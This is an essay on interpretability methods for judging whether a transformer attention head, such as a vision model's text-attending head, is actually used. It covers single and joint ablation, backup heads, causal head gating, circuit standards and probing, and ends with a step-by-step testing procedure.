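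Removing a single head reduced the favoured answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points even when the answer stayed the same, so counting changed answers can miss real effects. Muhumuza and Kalenzi counted changed diagnoses in their X-ray study. Measuring the change in each diagnosis's probability would have been a more sensitive test.

Gong and colleagues measured duplication and compensation together in GPT-2 Small, using the three name movers and eight known backups. The right name initially scored 2.57 points higher than the wrong one.

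| Heads removed | Sum of separate reductions | Reduction when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

As with min(1, a + b), removing either group does little, but removing both does much more damage than the separate effects would suggest. To test whether the backups were compensating, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their original values. The right name's lead fell another 0.57 points, so part of the compensation depended on changes in the backups' outputs.

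Their method, conditional co-ablation, searches for such backups. It starts with a set of main heads M and gives every other head u the score

E(u, after removing M) − E(u, in the intact model)

where E is the size of the change in the model's predictions when researchers remove u. In the earlier example, if M contains only a, then b scores 1 − 0 = 1 and n scores 0 − 0 = 0. Subtracting the effect in the intact model prevents a head that was always important from looking like a backup.

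The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.94), compared with 60 per cent for single zero ablation. With mean ablation, the figures were 97 and 75 per cent. However, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups. The list of eight known backups may be incomplete, so other heads may also contribute to self-repair.

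The results depended heavily on the choice of main heads. Gong and colleagues tried 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the average AUC fell to about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the AUC to 0.74. They had a list of known backups only for GPT-2 Small. In a broader test of four kinds of head in that model, the scores agreed with directly measured compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

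For the chirp model, researchers could start by removing all three heads that attend to text. They could then measure the effect of removing each of the other 141 heads, with and without those three in place. This would take 284 passes through a test set, including one with the intact model and one with only the three heads removed. If removing the text heads did little and no other head became more important, redundancy would be a much less likely explanation.

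The same problem arises inside a single head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Blocking attention to either of the first two positions shifts all the weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Blocking both reduces the output to 0. If two patches show the same piece of axis text, blocking a head's attention to one of them could wrongly suggest that the head does not use the text.

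### Effects on the layer and on the output

Li and colleagues measured the importance of attention heads in a vision transformer in two ways. Output-level importance is how much removing a head changes the model's predictions, including the probability of the correct category. Layer-level importance is how much removing the head changes the direction of the vectors its attention layer produces, measured separately for the CLS token and the patches.

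These measures gave different results for a second-layer head that makes every patch attend to the one above it. Removing the head barely changed the predictions but strongly changed the layer's patch vectors across 1,000 photographs. A head in the next layer attends in a similar way, and Li and colleagues conclude that this later head hides the earlier one's importance. This is plausible, and removing both heads would test it.

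Layer-level importance measures how much removing a head changes its layer's output, whether or not later layers read that output. It could therefore be high for the unread head n, so it does not show by itself that the model uses a head. A head that matters much more to its layer than to the predictions is a good candidate for removal together with other heads.

Focused attention is also a poor guide to importance. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. Two of its first-layer heads had equally focused attention, with an entropy of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (all attention on one position) to 1 (evenly spread). On a task whose answer was ab + c, removing the first of these heads changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, roughly five times as much as removing any other head.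 Removing the second had almost no effect.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a head can attend selectively without being necessary for the prediction. Their results support this, but they removed heads one at a time, so the second head could still be a duplicate or a backup.

They also altered the inputs and then restored one head's original output to see how much of the original prediction returned. Each layer has heads numbered 0, 1 and 2. At their best layers, heads 0, 1 and 2 restored 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations, although the largest effects of removing them were 0.015, 0.016 and 0.076. A head can therefore carry information that would restore a prediction even when removing it does little harm.

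### Sorting heads with trained gates

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) tests all the heads together, so researchers don't need to choose a group first. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trains the gates to help a language model predict the right answers, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. It then continues the training in two ways, once with slight pressure to open the gates and once with slight pressure to close them.

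| Type of head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Open | Open |
| Interfering | Closed | Closed |
| Irrelevant | Open | Closed |

A head's irrelevance score is G⁺(1 − G⁻), where G⁺ and G⁻ are its gate values under pressure to open and to close. The labels mostly predicted what happened when Nam and colleagues removed heads. Removing facilitating heads made the right answers less likely, removing interfering heads made them more likely, and removing irrelevant heads made little difference.

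But "irrelevant" means only that the model can do without the head while certain others remain. With gates, the output in the earlier example becomes min(1, g_a + g_b) when the feature is present. Pressure to open sets both gates to 1. Under pressure to close, the output is right with either g_a = 1 and g_b = 0 or g_a = 0 and g_b = 1. One run could therefore classify head a as facilitating and head b as irrelevant, while another run did the opposite.

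Real models show the same instability. Nam and colleagues trained the gates ten times for each of three tasks in each of four Llama 3 models. In the smallest model, only 1.2 per cent of heads were facilitating in all ten runs on a grammar task, but 72.1 per cent were facilitating in at least one. On mathematics, the figures were 38.3 and 81.1 per cent. Across all the tasks, 84 per cent of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. The remaining 16 per cent are more likely to be unused than heads labelled irrelevant in a single run.

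### What would show that a head is unused

| Test | Result expected for an unused head | Other explanations for that result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the head alone | No change in the predictions | Duplicates, backups or unsuitable inputs |
| Swap its outputs between inputs | No change in the predictions | Duplicates that hide the change, a dormant backup or unsuitable inputs |
| Remove it with suspected duplicates | No more damage than without those duplicates alone | A duplicate outside the group, or unsuitable inputs |
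| Conditional co-ablation | No effect before or after removing the main heads | The wrong set of main heads, or unsuitable inputs |
| Layer-level importance | Could be high or low | Says little about whether later layers use the head |
| Causal head gating | Irrelevant in every run | Duplicates that stayed open each time, or unsuitable inputs |

None of these tests can rule out an effect from every combination of heads. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups in total. Testing every pair would be practical for a small model, but it would miss three heads that duplicate one another, because removing any two leaves the third in place. Bahador's 13 heads form only 8,191 groups, so researchers could test them all, but the tests could still miss the heads' importance if another head in the model duplicates their role.

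Checking whether a head's output varies across inputs avoids this problem. A head that writes exactly the same vectors for every input gives the model no information about the input, whatever the other heads do. Mean-ablating it would leave the model unchanged, and adding it to any group of mean-ablated heads would make no further difference. This could apply to Bahador's first-layer text head if the axis labels never vary and the head attends to almost nothing else.

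Researchers could check by measuring how much the head's output at each position varies across the spectrograms. If it varies little, the head probably does not help to locate the chirp in those images, although later layers could amplify a small difference. If it varies substantially, they would still need to find out whether the model uses that variation.

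## How to treat such heads when explaining a model's behaviour

A head's output may vary with the text in a figure without affecting the model's predictions. A text head can therefore belong in a list of the model's heads without belonging in an explanation of a prediction. Bahador's table of 13 heads is such a list. An explanation of how the model locates chirps should include only the heads that contribute to its answers, and the table alone cannot show which of the 13 do.

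### Standards for an explanation

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three standards to help decide which heads belong in an explanation. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences with two names, such as the one about John and Mary, and identified a circuit, which is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average lead of the right name over the wrong one. To calculate F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. C \ K is the circuit with a set of heads K removed.

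- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The circuit must perform about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every group K of heads in the circuit. The circuit and the model must still perform alike after losing the same heads.
- Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to have some group K of other heads for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Removing v must make a difference, if only after the removal of some others.

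In the earlier example with the output min(1, a + b), heads a and b duplicate each other, and no later layer uses head n's output. A circuit containing only a is faithful because a alone gives the right output. It is not complete, because removing a from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the model's at 1. Adding b makes the circuit complete, and both heads pass the minimality test because each affects the output once the other is removed. Head n fails that test because removing it never changes the output, whichever other heads are missing. A duplicated text head therefore belongs in the explanation, while one that no later layer uses belongs only in the inventory, even though removing either head alone has no effect.

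The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads and reproduced 87 per cent of the model's lead. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came closer, with a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.46, but removing whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete. A circuit can therefore match the model almost perfectly and still lack important heads. The larger circuit was not fully complete either. A targeted search found a group of heads whose removal opened a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, compared with an original lead of 3.56.

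Including dormant backup heads makes sense if the explanation also has to predict what happens when researchers remove heads, though including them may seem odd if the question is only why the model gave one particular answer.

F also depends on the inputs it is averaged over. CLIP's text heads would probably fail the minimality test on photographs without text, but they clearly matter on photographs with misleading words. Replacement averages depend on the inputs too. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. Similarly, if all the spectrograms have the same axis labels, averaging a text head's output over them would preserve its information about the labels. Averaging over figures with different axes would remove more of that information.

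Single ablations can also make a head look more necessary than it is. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit, using a toy network that combines its components by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. In a simpler version, three components each output the same bit x. Removing one makes the result wrong whenever x is 1, but removing two makes it right again. Something similar could happen if one head writes information about text and a later head subtracts it. Removing either one alone would harm the predictions, but removing both would not. The smallest circuit that reproduces the predictions would omit both heads, but an explanation of what the model does should include them and describe them as cancelling each other.

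A good faithfulness score does not guarantee a good explanation. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the model's answers on new inputs. They also compared pairs of altered versions of a known circuit that compares years. The worse version scored higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs with resampling and 53.4 per cent with zero ablation. They also used resampling to judge which version was worse, which favours resampling in this comparison. Still, anyone who calls a head unnecessary should state which ablation method they used.

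A head's absence from one circuit is also weak evidence that the model does not use it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but these connections were also useful for words of other frequencies. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency produced different circuits. If a text head appears in the circuit for one kind of spectrogram but not another, researchers should therefore test both circuits on both kinds before concluding that the head is specialised.

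### Encoded and used information

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode information that their task does not require. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recover tense from the models' internal vectors. For one type of model trained this way, the probe identified the tense of new sentences 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for a model trained on the same amount of mixed data and 50 per cent for guessing.

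Much of this information came from pretraining. The models started with pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison, starting with random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. These were recurrent networks, not transformers, but a text head in a model fine-tuned on figures with constant axes is in a similar situation.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the information that a probe can find. They trained a probe on BERT's final vectors, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until new probes did little better than always choosing the most common answer. A probe could originally identify the start of a phrase 85.1 per cent of the time, but deleting that information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Deleting information about parts of speech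 lowered it from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7 per cent, so most of the damage came from losing the information about parts of speech.

In those tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in pretraining, deleting the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3 per cent. Information that appears unused in one setting can therefore matter a little in another.

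Deletion can also remove too little. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), deleting information about the correct answer itself left a model's accuracy mostly unaffected. The model could hardly have answered without that information, so its vectors probably contained redundant copies.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that a model can use a property only if its vectors contain it. A failed probe is therefore evidence that the model does not use the property, although Barez and colleagues note that the probe may be too weak. Lampinen and colleagues favour counting a pattern of activity as a representation only if researchers can consistently decode the property from it and changing the activity changes the system's behaviour as expected. Decoding is enough to list a text head in the inventory, but using the head to explain the model's behaviour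 also requires evidence that changing its activity changes that behaviour as expected.

### An ordered procedure

These steps first establish what a head responds to, then whether the model uses it. They take a text head as the example.

1. Run the head on photographs, documents and other charts as well as the original data, because a narrow dataset can hide a second function. Examine the inputs on which its output is largest, not only those with the clearest attention maps.
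2. Move the text without changing it, then change it without moving it, for example by replacing it with a texture of equal contrast.
3. Measure the length of the head's output and how much it changes with the text, because a head can attend strongly to a patch and take almost nothing from it.
4. Compare the head's attention and output before and after fine-tuning. This helps to show where the behaviour came from, but not whether the model uses it.
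5. Change the text in the input and measure the predictions. Make an equally large change elsewhere in the image as a control.
6. Remove the head alone, then together with other heads that respond to text, because duplicates can hide each other's effects. Compare the result with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 on data from another source, or on data in which the text has a different relationship to the label. A head that does nothing on one dataset may matter on another.

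Steps 5 and 6 test whether the model uses the text and whether it needs the heads. To measure how much of the text's effect passes through those heads, researchers can show the model an edited image while holding the text heads' outputs at their values for the original image. Suppose that halving the numbers on the time axis lowers the predicted start time by 10 seconds on average, but by only 4 seconds when the text heads are held fixed. Those heads then account for about 60 per cent of the effect, and the rest passes through other parts of the model.

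### From results to a description

Kadem and Zheng distinguish plausible explanations, which match human intuition, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when researchers intervene. The attention map alone is enough to make "text detector" a plausible label. The table gives more cautious descriptions for six common patterns of results.

| Diagnosis | Results | Suitable description | Where it belongs |
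|---|---|---|---|
| Position habit | Attention stays in place when the text moves or disappears | "Attends to the lower margin, whatever is there" | Inventory, unless the predictions depend on the head |
| Attention sink | Attention is heavy, but the output is short and hardly changes with the text | "Attends to text but writes little on these images" | Inventory |
| Inherited and unused | The pretrained head also responds to text, and neither editing the text nor removing the text heads changes the predictions, even on shifted data | "Responded to text before fine-tuning and still does; we found no sign that the model uses it" | Inventory |
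| Useful reference frame | Editing the axes changes the predictions correctly, partly through this head | "Helps to convert positions into seconds" | Explanation |
| Shortcut | Predictions follow the text even when it points to the wrong answer, partly through this head | "Carries information about the hospital that affects the diagnosis" | Explanation |
| Dormant but usable | The head has little effect on ordinary inputs, but a clear effect with unusual text or after the removal of other heads | "Has little effect on ordinary photographs, but changes answers when misleading words appear" | Explanation where it has an effect, otherwise inventory |

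A useful reference frame and a shortcut both make predictions depend on the text in an image. To tell them apart, researchers have to edit the text and compare the new prediction with the right answer for the edited image. Halving the numbers on a time axis should change the prediction because it also halves the start time shown in the figure, but the diagnosis should stay the same after a hospital code is swapped, since the patient's lungs have not changed.

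The diagnoses can overlap, as when a head inherited from pretraining becomes part of a shortcut. Writing "we found no sign that the model uses this head" is safer than calling the head "irrelevant", because no practical set of tests covers every input and every combination of heads.

### Layer 1, head 1 of the chirp model

Bahador's text head has been through very little of this procedure.

| Question | Evidence so far |
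|---|---|
| Where does the head attend? | Mostly to axis labels, numbers and titles, judging by averaged maps of spectrograms |
| Does it have another function on other images? | Unknown |
| Does it respond to text or to position? | Unknown |
| How much does it write, and does this change with the text? | Unknown |
| Did it behave this way before fine-tuning? | Unknown, though the apparently frozen keys make it plausible |
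| Do the predictions depend on the text? | Unknown, as is whether the axes vary |
| What happens when researchers remove it alone? | The loss rises by an average of 0.11% for heads in layers 1 to 3; the text gives no figure for this head |
| What happens when they remove it with similar heads? | Unknown |
| Does it matter on shifted data? | Unknown |

Even the single ablation is hard to interpret. Bahador describes setting a head's query, key and value weights to zero, but does not mention its bias terms or LoRA corrections. If either stayed in place, the head would still have produced some output.

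We cannot yet rule out any of the six diagnoses, although a shortcut would require text that varies with the chirp. A fair description would be: "On the spectrograms examined, this head's attention falls mostly on areas with text. We do not know whether it responds to the text itself, nor whether the model uses its output." That is enough for a provisional entry in the inventory. We do not yet have a good reason to include the head in an explanation of how the model locates chirps, or to call it irrelevant to the task.

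### Pruning, removing and monitoring

Bahador suggests using fewer early heads if the amount of computation matters. Kadem and Zheng cite earlier studies in which researchers could remove most heads from a transformer without a catastrophic loss of performance. But removing the 13 heads here would reduce computation only slightly, because they have about 2.6 million weights, or 3 per cent of the 85 million in the model's layers. Setting their outputs to zero would not reduce it at all unless the software also skipped the calculations.

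Pruning is most reasonable for a model with one fixed task, like the chirp model. Even then, researchers should remove all the chosen heads together and check accuracy on the full range of inputs the model will receive. Pruning a more general model requires more caution. In the Llama 3 models that Nam and colleagues studied, about 63 per cent of heads were irrelevant to a grammar task by their measure, but only 39 per cent to mathematics.

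Removing heads to make a model more robust is a different proposal. Bahador recommends it for heads that contribute to bias, whereas Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that it cannot work reliably because many components carry the unwanted information. In the CLIP experiments, removing a small group of text heads prevented many errors, but much of the text's influence remained. Removal can therefore be a useful partial remedy when tests show that the chosen heads carry a large share of the effect. Removal would be harmful if the same heads helped the model to read an axis.

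Muhumuza and Kalenzi prefer removing annotations from the training images or discouraging the identified heads from using the annotations during training. They did not test either remedy.

Their advice to audit a model before it moves to another hospital is more convincing. A new scanner may stamp a different code, put it elsewhere or leave it out. A list of heads that respond to annotations would show which of these changes to test. The list would also be useful after further fine-tuning, which could give an unused head a role. Each entry should record the feature, the inputs tested and the size of any effect.

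Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest automatically flagging heads that concentrate their attention on a single patch. This would be an easy way to find candidates, but it would miss a head that spread its attention over several words. They also overstate the case for auditing a model's internals when they argue that it finds problems that testing its behaviour cannot. Swapping the annotations on X-rays is a test of behaviour, and it could reveal whether the diagnosis depends on them.

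Researchers can leave a head out of an explanation if neither editing the feature nor removing the relevant heads together affects the predictions on the inputs the explanation covers. They can still keep it on the list for later audits, because a text head that doesn't matter for diagnoses at one hospital may become important at another.

### Two checks to do first

Computing time is not the main obstacle to running the full procedure on a model as small as Bahador's. Bahador and Lankarany report inference times of about 140 seconds, presumably for all 20,000 test images. At that speed, removing each of the 144 heads in turn would take about 5.6 hours, or about 17 minutes with 1,000 images. Nam and colleagues could train their gates in minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

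Designing good edits, collecting broader data and interpreting the results would take more work, especially for language models, where changing one feature of a text often changes others. But only heads that someone wants to make a claim about need the full procedure.

The best first check is to change the text in the input images and measure how the predictions change. The second is to measure how the head's output changes on the same pairs of images. Both measurements come from the same two passes through the model, which would take less than five minutes for the chirp model on the full test set. Editing the input also avoids the main weakness of ablating a single head, because any duplicate heads receive the altered text too. The edits should include removing the text altogether, in case the head responds to the presence of text rather than its content.

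If the predictions and the head's output both change, the head may belong in the explanation, and joint ablation should come next. If only the predictions change, the model probably uses the text through other heads. If only the head's output changes, researchers should keep the head in the inventory for now and test it again when the data change. If neither changes, "text head" is probably the wrong name.
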